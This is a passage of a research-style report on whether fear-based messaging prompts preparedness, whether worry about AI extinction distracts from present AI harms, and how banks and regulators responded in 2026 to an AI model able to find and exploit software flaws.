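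The strongest predictor of preparing was knowing other people who had prepared, with a standardised coefficient of 0.33. Someone whose acquaintances had done one more of the four things had typically done about a third of an extra thing themselves, after allowing for the other factors. Receiving specific advice (0.17) and believing that the measures work (0.18) also predicted preparation. People who knew others who had prepared were more likely to think the measures effective, presumably because they assumed those others had a reason.

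Wood and colleagues recommend that officials tell people what to do about a risk instead of concentrating on the risk itself. Their advice agrees with the experiments, but their survey doesn't test it, because they didn't include how frightened people were or how much they had heard about the danger. People also tend to have friends who resemble them, so a cautious person may store water and know others who do without having copied anybody. Only 35 percent of the eligible households took part, and those who agreed to a long interview about terrorism may have been unusually interested in the subject.

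Fear may still matter at certain moments. Wood and colleagues note that living through a disaster may be the strongest motivator to prepare, but that its effect usually disappears within two years. A frightening AI incident might likewise make people willing to listen to a security team's advice for a short time, which helps only if the team has the advice ready.

Later surveys by FEMA, the US emergency agency, show that a sense of danger can do little to make people prepare if they lack confidence. *The Positive Influence of Individual-Level Disaster Preparedness* reports that at least 80 percent of respondents in 2021 to 2023 thought a pandemic likely or very likely. Among people who were less than moderately confident that they could prepare for one, most hadn't. Part of this link must exist because storing food and masks makes people more confident. The figures are therefore compatible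 with Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that telling people they are able to act adds little.

### Zombies

In May 2011, the CDC tried to get attention by publishing advice on surviving a zombie apocalypse. It recommended the same steps as for a hurricane, such as storing water and agreeing on a place to meet. So many people tried to read the post that the server crashed.

In an experiment that Julia Fraustino and Liang Ma published in 2015, people who read a humorous zombie version of preparedness advice reported weaker intentions to protect themselves than people who read a serious version. Presumably the joke led some of them to take the subject less seriously.

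The experiment couldn't measure the campaign's main advantage, which was its reach, because the researchers put a version in front of every participant. Outside the laboratory, few people go looking for a hurricane leaflet. If the serious version persuaded ten readers in 100 to prepare and the zombie version only six, the zombie version would still prepare more people once it had 1.7 times as many readers. Dramatic accounts of AI may likewise persuade a smaller share of their readers to do anything useful but reach many more people, and so could prompt more useful action overall. Wider reach helped the CDC only because the joke led to sound advice, and an account that doesn't teach readers anything they can do would achieve very little even with a million of them.

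### Intentions and actions

Frightening messages usually increase fear much more than the intention to act. In *Virtual Flood Experience Enhances Preparedness Through Emotional and Neural Engagement*, about 500 people saw either flood videos or flood maps. The average video viewer was more frightened than about 90 percent of map viewers and had a stronger intention to prepare than about 58 percent of them.

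It is less clear whether intentions then lead to action, because researchers seldom check. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to uptake. Bigsby and Albarracín cite an earlier meta-analysis of behaviour alone, which included only eight studies and found an effect of 0.11 that could have been due to chance.

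Tannenbaum found the opposite. Messages that stressed both how severe a danger was and how exposed the audience was had a larger effect on behaviour (0.38 to 0.53) than on attitudes (0.12 to 0.28). One possible reason is that behaviour costs more to measure, so researchers may measure it mainly when they expect a message to succeed. Many researchers also asked people to report their own behaviour, and people who have just read a warning about smoking may not admit to another cigarette.

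The evidence that frightening messages change what people do is thin, and it is weaker for anything resembling AI risk than for vaccinations. Amsalem and Zoizner also found that framing hardly changes behaviour, though few of the frames they studied included a specific action to take.

### From the public to professionals

Most of this research concerns young members of the public. The average age in Tannenbaum's samples was about 23, and almost half of Bigsby and Albarracín's samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22. Schuetz and colleagues compared people at work with people at home and expected warnings to have less effect at work, but people in organisations reported more fear and more motivation to protect themselves. These were ordinary computer users, though. A security manager with a budget knows more about the threat, answers to other people, and reads warnings all day.

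No experiment in this literature tests what such a manager buys after reading a dramatic threat report, but the findings suggest how one could mislead her. Security firms usually include efficacy information, because their reports often end with a product that is supposed to stop the attack, as ESET's announcement of PromptLock did. Fear appeals seem to work best for one-time actions, such as buying that product. They seem to work less well for repeated actions, such as installing software fixes every week, checking every new supplier's bank details and removing former employees' passwords. A dramatic report might therefore persuade her and still shift money from these routines to a new product. This is a guess based on studies of vaccination and exercise, but companies could test it cheaply by comparing what teams spent in the months after receiving different reports.

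Even a manager who draws the right lesson may be unable to act on it. Renaud and Dupuis observe that few models of fear appeals consider whether people have the opportunity to act. Another warning to the clerk in the voice-cloning theft would have changed little, because she needed a rule that allowed her to keep a finance director waiting while she rang back, and her managers had let that rule lapse.

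Professionals also decide in groups, which can lead to other mistakes. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) says group biases were at least partly responsible for the crew of the US warship Vincennes mistaking an airliner for an attacker in 1988, and for the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The Vincennes crew were already afraid, and the research programme that followed produced training for whole teams in how to make decisions under stress.

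A rehearsal can teach people through fear in a way that a report can't. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* describes a theory that emotions mostly teach people after they act, so a driver who frightens himself by overtaking on a bend learns not to do it again. A bank could arrange a similar scare by having someone phone a clerk, imitate the finance director and ask for an urgent payment. A clerk who nearly sends the money will probably remember the rule about calling back to check, provided her managers don't punish her for the mistake.

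## Whether fear of AI catastrophe lowers concern about present harms

A frightening warning about AI could prompt people to act and still leave them worse prepared overall, if fear of a runaway AI made them care less about fraud, discrimination or fake sexual images. Many people have claimed that fear has this effect, but few have tested the claim.

### Who makes the claim

The argument that fear of AI catastrophe lowers concern about present harms became prominent in 2023. That May, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and company heads signed it. In June, the journal Nature ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises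 the editorial as arguing that talk of doom encourages countries to race to build AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that such talk lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion.

Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argue in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the real dangers are wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. They accuse company labs of producing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Bender still held this view in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering,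 Faculty Associate says* (2026).

People who fear catastrophe have the opposite complaint. In *Nature and the Machines*, a reply to the editorial, Price and Connelly (2023) argued that critics wanted to push the question of extinction aside or into the distant future. A 2026 essay by an AI safety advocate, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, says policymakers "are still worried about the wrong risks". The two camps can't both be right about the same officials at the same time, and both could be wrong if officials worry mostly about something else, such as losing a technological race.

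Most of these critics are describing companies and governments. They rarely argue that an ordinary reader who worries about extinction will worry less about deepfakes, but that is the claim researchers have tested most directly.

### The finite pool of worry

The claim that fear of AI catastrophe lowers individuals' concern about present harms resembles the "finite pool of worry", an idea from research on climate change. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when one threat alarms them more, others alarm them less. The 2008 recession seemed to support this, because concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States while the economy was weak.

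COVID-19 let researchers test whether a large new worry lowers concern about an existing one. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. Ratings of its seriousness for "you and your family" fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent of respondents chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

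People did talk about climate change less. Its share of British tweets fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent in the six months after it began. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but didn't worry about it less. The paper, which Weber co-wrote, concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

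Other studies of the pandemic found a small fall in climate concern in Norway and a rise in several European countries. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, review these and add a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among people who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56 percent were highly worried about extreme weather, against 44 percent of those it had affected least. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that a severe crisis makes people more alert to other dangers. But they surveyed people only once, so the difference could also arise because some people give high answers to every question about worry and hardship.

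Competing threats may reduce support for policies more easily than they reduce worry. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a 2025 experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression lowered Europeans' support for climate policies, compared with a message about climate change alone. An experiment in Germany found that the war in Ukraine didn't reduce people's willingness to support climate measures. These results conflict, but they matter more for preparedness than the surveys of worry do, because preparing requires staff and tools that somebody has to vote for or pay for.

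Losing attention can also matter in itself. Leaf Van Boven, a psychologist whose experiments CU Boulder (2020) describes, found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. This is a problem for surveys of worry, because asking people how much climate change worries them briefly restores the attention that the pandemic had taken away. The answers may show how worried people are when someone reminds them of climate change, which doesn't happen on most days.

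Because extinction and deepfakes are both AI risks, alarm about one may spread to the other more easily than alarm about COVID-19 spread to climate change. The two AI risks are also more likely to compete for the same money, since a government may make one small AI office responsible for both.

### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

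Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present harms, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

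Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause or be capable of causing each outcome ("capability"). Hoes and Gilardi realised this measure might mix two judgements, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years ("likelihood") and how significant it would be if it happened ("impact"). The third study used all three measures.

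The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis is right, the same headlines should also lower ratings of present harms. The table gives the changes in those ratings, with P values in brackets.

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
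|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

A P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat values under 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance if the headlines had no effect, so the P values in the table include a correction that makes the test stricter.

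Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is significant after the correction. The exception is in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the corrected threshold. This may be a contrast effect, in which a biased hiring program looks less serious to somebody who has just read about the end of humanity. If so, the headlines changed the standard people used to judge present harms, which could still influence what they want the government to do first.

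The third study didn't reproduce the drop. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11, and its uncorrected P value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. That range excludes the second study's fall of 0.42 but not a small fall. The third study deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement in each category rather than one picked at random. But half the people in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American, so there could still be a real effect in Britain. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be hard to notice in anyone's behaviour.

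In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. The equal ratings are strange, since an existential harm would be a catastrophe for the whole species, and they suggest that the impact question only crudely measures how large people think a harm would be.

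### What the headlines leave out

The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make Americans dismiss the present harms of AI. Random assignment rules out the explanation that some people worry about everything, which the Ukrainian survey couldn't rule out. The paper's title is more sweeping than this finding. Hoes came closer to what she and Gilardi showed when she said, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

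Participants read five headlines once and answered questions in the same session, whereas someone who follows the news may see hundreds of such stories over a year. The participants were volunteers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the sample for ideology and gender, but people who answer surveys regularly may know more about AI than most people do. The present harms that the article names include bias, misinformation, job losses and deepfake pornography, but not fraud or phishing. Applying the result to those two harms is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

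A bigger gap in the experiments is that the headlines about extinction didn't replace other stories, such as an article about deepfakes, that participants would otherwise have read, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story off it. The experiments therefore test whether worry is limited but not whether attention is, and the pandemic studies found a limit only for attention.

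A participant may also rate every danger ten out of ten, whereas a finance ministry has to choose what to fund. In the first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank dangers and to say whether they would support a petition for responsible AI. These measures come closer to a choice between priorities, but Hoes and Gilardi judge the distraction hypothesis by the ratings.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had been a prominent supporter of the distraction hypothesis, welcomed the study and said he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind over a year earlier for other reasons. He thought that neither individuals' opinions nor the groups that lobby governments had been distracted from present harms. In his view, campaigners on safety and on ethics had often benefited from each other's work, despite their reluctance to cooperate.

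### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the institutional version from articles and blog posts. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, so he has an interest in the outcome. Their version has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves. It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks. And it leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI.
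2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.

If both premises are true, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. For each effect in the first premise, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both this growth and the fear of AI catastrophe, and the extra money could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones.

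AI executives are prominent signatories of the extinction statement, but academics, politicians and philanthropists signed it too. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence on policy, and they usually played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues therefore attribute AI executives' influence to their money and power.

*Companies' framing.* Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which suggests that companies have to respond to present harms that damage their brands. Stressing catastrophe would also be a risky way to avoid regulation, because it might alarm politicians into regulating sooner.

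California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims behind the argument that fear of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms are largely unsupported. They argue that attention and resources given to one kind of risk don't always take away from the other, since rules against present harms may also reduce catastrophic risk. But they concede that there could be some distraction. People who worry about bias may want companies to clean up their training data, while people who worry about extinction may think that this would do nothing to prevent extinction.

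This is a fair judgment of the evidence critics had offered, but it is weaker as an argument that no distraction happens. As reconstructed, the first premise includes all four effects, while a critic needs only one of them to be real and large. The effect on legislation matters most for preparedness, and the reply to it consists of examples. Newsom's signature shows that politicians can still act on deepfakes, but not how many other bills their staff would have written if they had spent less time on catastrophe. The argument about companies also has a gap, because a company could respond quickly to an embarrassing product failure and still prefer hearings about superintelligence to hearings about its labour practices.

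### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald for evidence about public attention. Grunewald works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the camp concerned with existential risk. He examined what happened to interest in present harms after the burst of publicity about extinction in spring 2023.

Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher afterwards. Grunewald also estimated how searches for other topics moved with searches about existential risk, controlling for general interest in AI. For most topics he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4, possibly because the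 publicity she objected to led people to look her up.

The estimates assume that nothing else drove both kinds of search, and Grunewald grants that this is unlikely to be true. A lawsuit or a popular film, for example, could have affected both. People may also search for a critic's name without caring about her cause. And because ChatGPT was drawing millions of people to questions about AI, interest in present harms could have grown but still been smaller than it would have been without the extinction stories.

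Grunewald found that several critics of present AI gained Twitter followers faster during the publicity, and he found no sign that funders had stopped supporting their organisations. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant. But foundations plan such grants months ahead, so this award is weak evidence of how funders responded to a debate that had begun that spring. The data also end in late 2023, long before the extinction coverage of September 2026.

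Grunewald thinks the size of the extinction risk from AI matters more than whether worrying about it distracts from present harms. If the chance of extinction is tiny, he argues, it deserves no attention whether or not it crowds anything out, and if the chance is substantial, it deserves a great deal. He is right, but people who can't settle how large the risk is still have to write this year's budgets, and they need to know whether money for one danger is likely to come out of the other.

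### Newer studies of the public, experts and officials

A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, still treats the question as contested. It cites Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the idea that fear of AI catastrophe distracts individuals from present harms, but leaves open how that fear affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. On the other side, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

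Other recent studies haven't repeated the experiment, but they suggest that extinction worries the public less than other AI risks do. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried participants most among 16 concerns about AI. Because these studies compare responses to different dangers at one moment, they can't show whether concern about scams would have been higher if nobody had mentioned extinction.

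Experts disagree about which AI risks are most concerning. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for the next five years. The largest share, 26.8 percent, chose weapons and cyberattacks, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from random choices. Concentrated power, disinformation and dangerous capabilities followed closely. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), several members of a panel on European AI policy said that near- and mid-term harms concerned them more than existential risk.

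Officials have more say over preparedness than either group, and the best recent evidence about them is a survey of US national security professionals reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Seventy-two percent put deliberate misuse by adversaries, for instance to create biological or cyber weapons, among their top three AI threats. Eighty-seven percent thought AI could work out sensitive information from open or commercially available sources, but only 6 percent put that in their top three.

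*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) gives a similar example. Only 10 percent of respondents rated AI-enabled content analysis for automating threats a critical risk, the lowest share for any option. Ritika Verma, who led the work on the data, was surprised because AI is good at such analysis and it is "what we're actually seeing happening".

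The distraction hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the survey can't show that dramatic stories produced it. The officials may have judged that a biological weapon has the higher expected loss. The timing could have affected the answers, since the survey ran from 30 April 2026, just after the news about Claude Mythos, to 15 July. The Future of Life Institute supported the work.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could brief a random half of a group of officials on catastrophic AI and the other half on an unrelated subject, then ask everyone to divide the same budget among measures against fraud, measures against catastrophe and work outside AI. The third option matters because officials might take the money for catastrophic risk from roads or defence without cutting spending on fraud.

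## How security teams and financial supervisors responded to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them without expert guidance. Banks, security teams and regulators began to respond within days. Their response helps test the last two steps of the distraction hypothesis, that money and rules follow concern and that they then go to the wrong problems. For a security team, this usually means fixing the wrong flaws.

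### Which flaws to fix first

Software makers publish more patches than most organisations can install at once, partly because staff have to test each one in case it breaks something else. Security teams therefore have to decide which flaws to fix first.

Many security teams sort software flaws by severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker could use it and how much damage that would do. Scores of 7 or more count as high or critical. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, based on the flaws they have used before. Teams can also work from a list of published flaws that attackers are already using. The best-known is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

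Suppose a team has 1,000 open flaws and time to fix 100, and attackers will eventually use 50 of the 1,000. Of all the flaws, 600 are severe, including 40 of the 50 that attackers will use. If the team starts with the severe flaws, and their scores don't help predict which ones attackers will choose, it can expect to fix about 7 of the 50 (100 × 40/600).

Now suppose attackers are already using 8 of the severe flaws, and all 8 are on CISA's list. If the team fixes those first and uses its other 92 fixes on the rest of the severe group, it catches 8 + 92 × 32/592, or about 13.

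| How the team chooses its 100 fixes | Flaws caught, of the 50 that attackers will use |
|---|---|
| At random | 5 |
| Most severe first | About 7 |
| Known exploited flaws, then severe ones | About 13 |
| A prediction score whose top 100 contains 30 of the 50 | 30 |

If the team chose flaws by severity alone, it would have to fix about 450 to catch 30. A good ranking would therefore help as much as having four and a half times the staff.

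The real share of dangerous flaws is probably lower than in this example. Garrity (2026) found in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that there were 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 added to CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, in the first half of 2026. His employer, VulnCheck, sells data on exploited flaws, so it benefits when customers rank flaws this way.

Each method has gaps. A flaw joins a list of exploited flaws only after attackers have used it. In Garrity's data, 23 percent of the exploited flaws showed signs of use on or before the day they entered the catalogue, so no list could have protected the earliest victims. Lists also differ. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 flaws against its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. A prediction score is based on past attacks, so it may underrate kinds of flaws that attackers have just begun to use.

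None of the three methods accounts for where a flaw sits in a particular organisation, so the team has to supply that knowledge itself. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) points out that a new flaw on an isolated machine can matter much less than an old one on an internet-facing system.

### Patching was slowing down before Mythos

Organisations were far from keeping up even with the short list of flaws in CISA's catalogue, according to Verizon's breach data. In 2025 the more than 13,000 organisations Verizon studied fully fixed only 26 percent of those flaws, down from 38 percent the year before, CyberScoop reports. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

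Organisations may have been patching as much as before. The share of flaws fixed fell from 38 to 26 percent, but the number of flaws at a typical organisation rose from 11 to 16, which works out to about four repairs each time. This calculation is rough, because the percentages cover all the organisations while the flaw counts are for a typical one. But the result is what one would expect if each team could make a fixed number of repairs while the list grew.

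Attackers can act in much less than 43 days. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) describes a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an AI research agent found by itself. Google's researchers saw one group of attackers using it within four days of its publication, and five more groups within seven.

That happened around February, two months before the Mythos announcement, so the security teams that Mythos alarmed were already behind on fixing flaws that criminals were using.

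### What officials asked for

Anthropic warned on its launch page that if capabilities like those of Mythos spread, the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It kept Mythos from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave a group of companies access so that they could fix their software first.

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the largest US banks in Washington, a meeting that the OECD's software recorded as a hazard. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, many of whom were in town for another event. The officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions.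 Bloomberg's sources mentioned no new rule. Anthropic had talked to US officials about the model before announcing it, so the speed of the meeting doesn't mean that Bessent and Powell were reacting to headlines.

On 1 May Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. He reasoned that decades of shortcuts had left many undiscovered flaws in all kinds of software, which skilled people with AI could now find quickly. Computer Weekly quotes him predicting a "forced correction".

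The FCA, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, then issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury on 15 May. They judged that frontier models could already hack better, faster and more cheaply than a skilled human, and that firms that had neglected security fundamentals would become more exposed.

| Who | What they asked firms to do | What was new |
|---|---|---|
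| US Treasury and Federal Reserve, 7 April | Know about the risk and take precautions | The urgency |
| NCSC, 1 May | Fix internet-facing systems first, automate updates, patch more often, consider retiring old systems that nobody can secure | The expected number of patches |
| FCA, Bank of England and Treasury, 15 May | Teach boards about the risk, fix flaws faster, check suppliers and open-source software, limit access, be able to recover quickly, consider insurance | Boards' knowledge of frontier AI, and AI-enabled defences to match the speed of attacks |

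Almost everything in the middle column was already good practice before Mythos. The British authorities acknowledged in a footnote that their note was "not intended to introduce new expectations". Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, recommends that defenders patch faster, use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and keep thorough logs, and acknowledges that this advice "is not new".

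The clearest new deadline came from CISA. Garrity describes a directive, BOD 26-04, that recommends fixing flaws in as little as three days when, for instance, attackers are already using them, can automate the attack, or can reach the system from the internet. This kind of ranking did well in the example, but the directive's deadline is much shorter.

Officials therefore seem to have responded to a dramatic story with mundane advice rather than exotic defences, but the story still shaped which advice they gave. The British statement on frontier AI doesn't mention impersonation fraud, although losses reported to the FBI are far larger for AI-related scams than for ransomware. The omission is reasonable, because the statement concerned cyber resilience and banks answer for payment fraud under other rules. But a board that learned about AI mainly from this statement could conclude that hacking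 was its only AI problem.

### "The wrong fight"

In a CSIS essay on preparing for "the wrong fight" after the Mythos announcement, Jiwon Lim argues that fears of AI-driven cyberattacks are understandable but misplaced. AI was mostly making existing methods faster and cheaper. Even in a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, where an attacker used Claude Code and ChatGPT to search hundreds of servers, one person directed every stage. Mythos was available only to selected companies, and a wide gap remained between what a laboratory could do and what criminals were doing.

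Lim's strongest evidence for her priorities is that 82 percent of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malicious software. Weaknesses in how organisations check identity played a material role in almost 90 percent of the cases that the security firm Palo Alto Networks investigated. An intruder who has bought an employee's password doesn't need to exploit a software flaw, so he could still get into a bank that had patched every program.

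The reply is that faster discovery changes what the basics require. Once its discoverer reports it, a zero-day becomes an ordinary published flaw with a patch, and every user of the software has to install that patch before attackers work out what it repaired. Anthropic made this argument in its May update, saying that software security used to be limited by how fast people could find flaws and is now limited by how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them. The BeyondTrust case fits this argument well, because an AI agent discovered the flaw and several groups of attackers then exploited it in the ordinary way.

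Lim accepts much of this. She calls rapid patching an operational necessity, but recommends that defenders stop trying to patch every flaw before someone finds it. She wants them to divide networks into separate parts and limit what each account can do, so that no single flaw lets an attacker take over. Her recommendations are nearly the same as Anthropic's, and both include multi-factor authentication.

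They disagree mostly about emphasis, which could matter when a team has money for only one project. Lim would probably pay for better identity checks before more patching, and the intrusion figures she cites would support her. Someone who expects criminals to have models like Mythos within months might put patching first, because a large number of new flaws would make past breaches a poor guide to future ones. Neither view requires buying a product marketed as detecting AI-written zero-days, the purchase Lim most clearly warns against.

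A tool built for dramatic dangers can sometimes also help with mundane ones. Anthropic reports that Mythos helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. This is one case, chosen by the company that sells the model, and a rule about calling customers back might have caught the same fraud for much less money.

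### What the banks did

In May, the Reuters article *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reported that large US banks were in some cases taking days to patch flaws that they might once have left for weeks. Mythos was finding hundreds to thousands of flaws of low to moderate severity, and it was very good at combining several of them into one serious attack.

Such combinations are a problem for any team that ranks flaws by severity. CVSS normally scores flaws one at a time, so three flaws that together would let an intruder empty a database may each rank near the bottom of the list. The team can treat the whole chain as one severe problem, but only if it knows about the chain. Lim points out that chains also give defenders an advantage, because each step is another chance to catch the attacker and fixing a single flaw may be enough to break the chain.

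Smaller banks couldn't do this testing themselves. Mythos cost five times as much as Anthropic's best widely available model, and one of Reuters' sources said smaller banks also lacked the computing power to use it. The large banks shared some of their findings with the smaller ones. Bessent and Powell had summoned only banks whose failure would threaten the financial system, which made sense if they feared a general crisis. But American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* quotes an engineering executive, Bijan Sanii, who believed hundreds of fairly significant institutions weren't well protected. Ryan Hildebrand of Bankwell, a smaller bank, said the industry should concentrate on the outside companies that run banks' core systems, and that conversations about this had barely started.

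The heads of the largest banks sounded calmer in public than some of them apparently were in private. Morgan Stanley's chief executive told investors that protecting infrastructure was "not a new phenomenon". Alexandra Mousavizadeh of the research firm Evident told American Banker that big banks expected to need a year for the necessary updates. Consultants and analysts expected larger security budgets. Sumeet Chabria of the consultancy ThoughtLinks thought that boards should be ready to double the budget for repairs. He thought hiring more analysts was the wrong response because only automated patching could keep up.

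Kobie (2026), in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*, reports that the bank added 1,000 outside contractors to its 3,000 existing staff. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a quarter, though that total included work on its anti-money-laundering controls after a large fine.

This is good evidence for the fourth step of the distraction hypothesis, that money follows concern. Bessent and Powell summoned the bank's chief executive in April, and by October the bank was paying for a third more security workers. It is weak evidence that the money was taken from other protections, because Moynihan's total doesn't show whether the bank cut anything else, and the new workers were installing patches, which Verizon's figures suggest the industry badly needed. Supervisors could settle the matter by asking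 banks what they spent on patching, identity checks and fraud prevention before and after April 2026.

### Whether the wave came

The patch wave arrived in 2026, and in July Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release. In September, experts projected 96,000 newly published flaws for all of 2026, according to Greig. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the total passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the 2025 figure.

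A wave of attacks is harder to find in the data. Garrity and Google's researchers each counted the flaws attackers used and got different results.

| Measure | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws published, Google | 5,045 in January 2026 | 10,740 in August 2026 | +113% |
| Flaws published, Garrity | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | +45% |
| Flaws attackers used, Google | 127 in 2025 (10.6 a month) | 141 from January to August 2026 (17.6 a month) | +67% a month |
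| Flaws attackers used, Garrity | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | +10% |

Garrity's count is much larger, at 495 flaws in six months. It includes old flaws that attackers had only recently begun to use, and a third of them affected website-management software such as WordPress plugins. Google's count covers two more months, July and August, when the number of published flaws peaked. In both counts, attackers used more flaws than before, but the number published grew faster.

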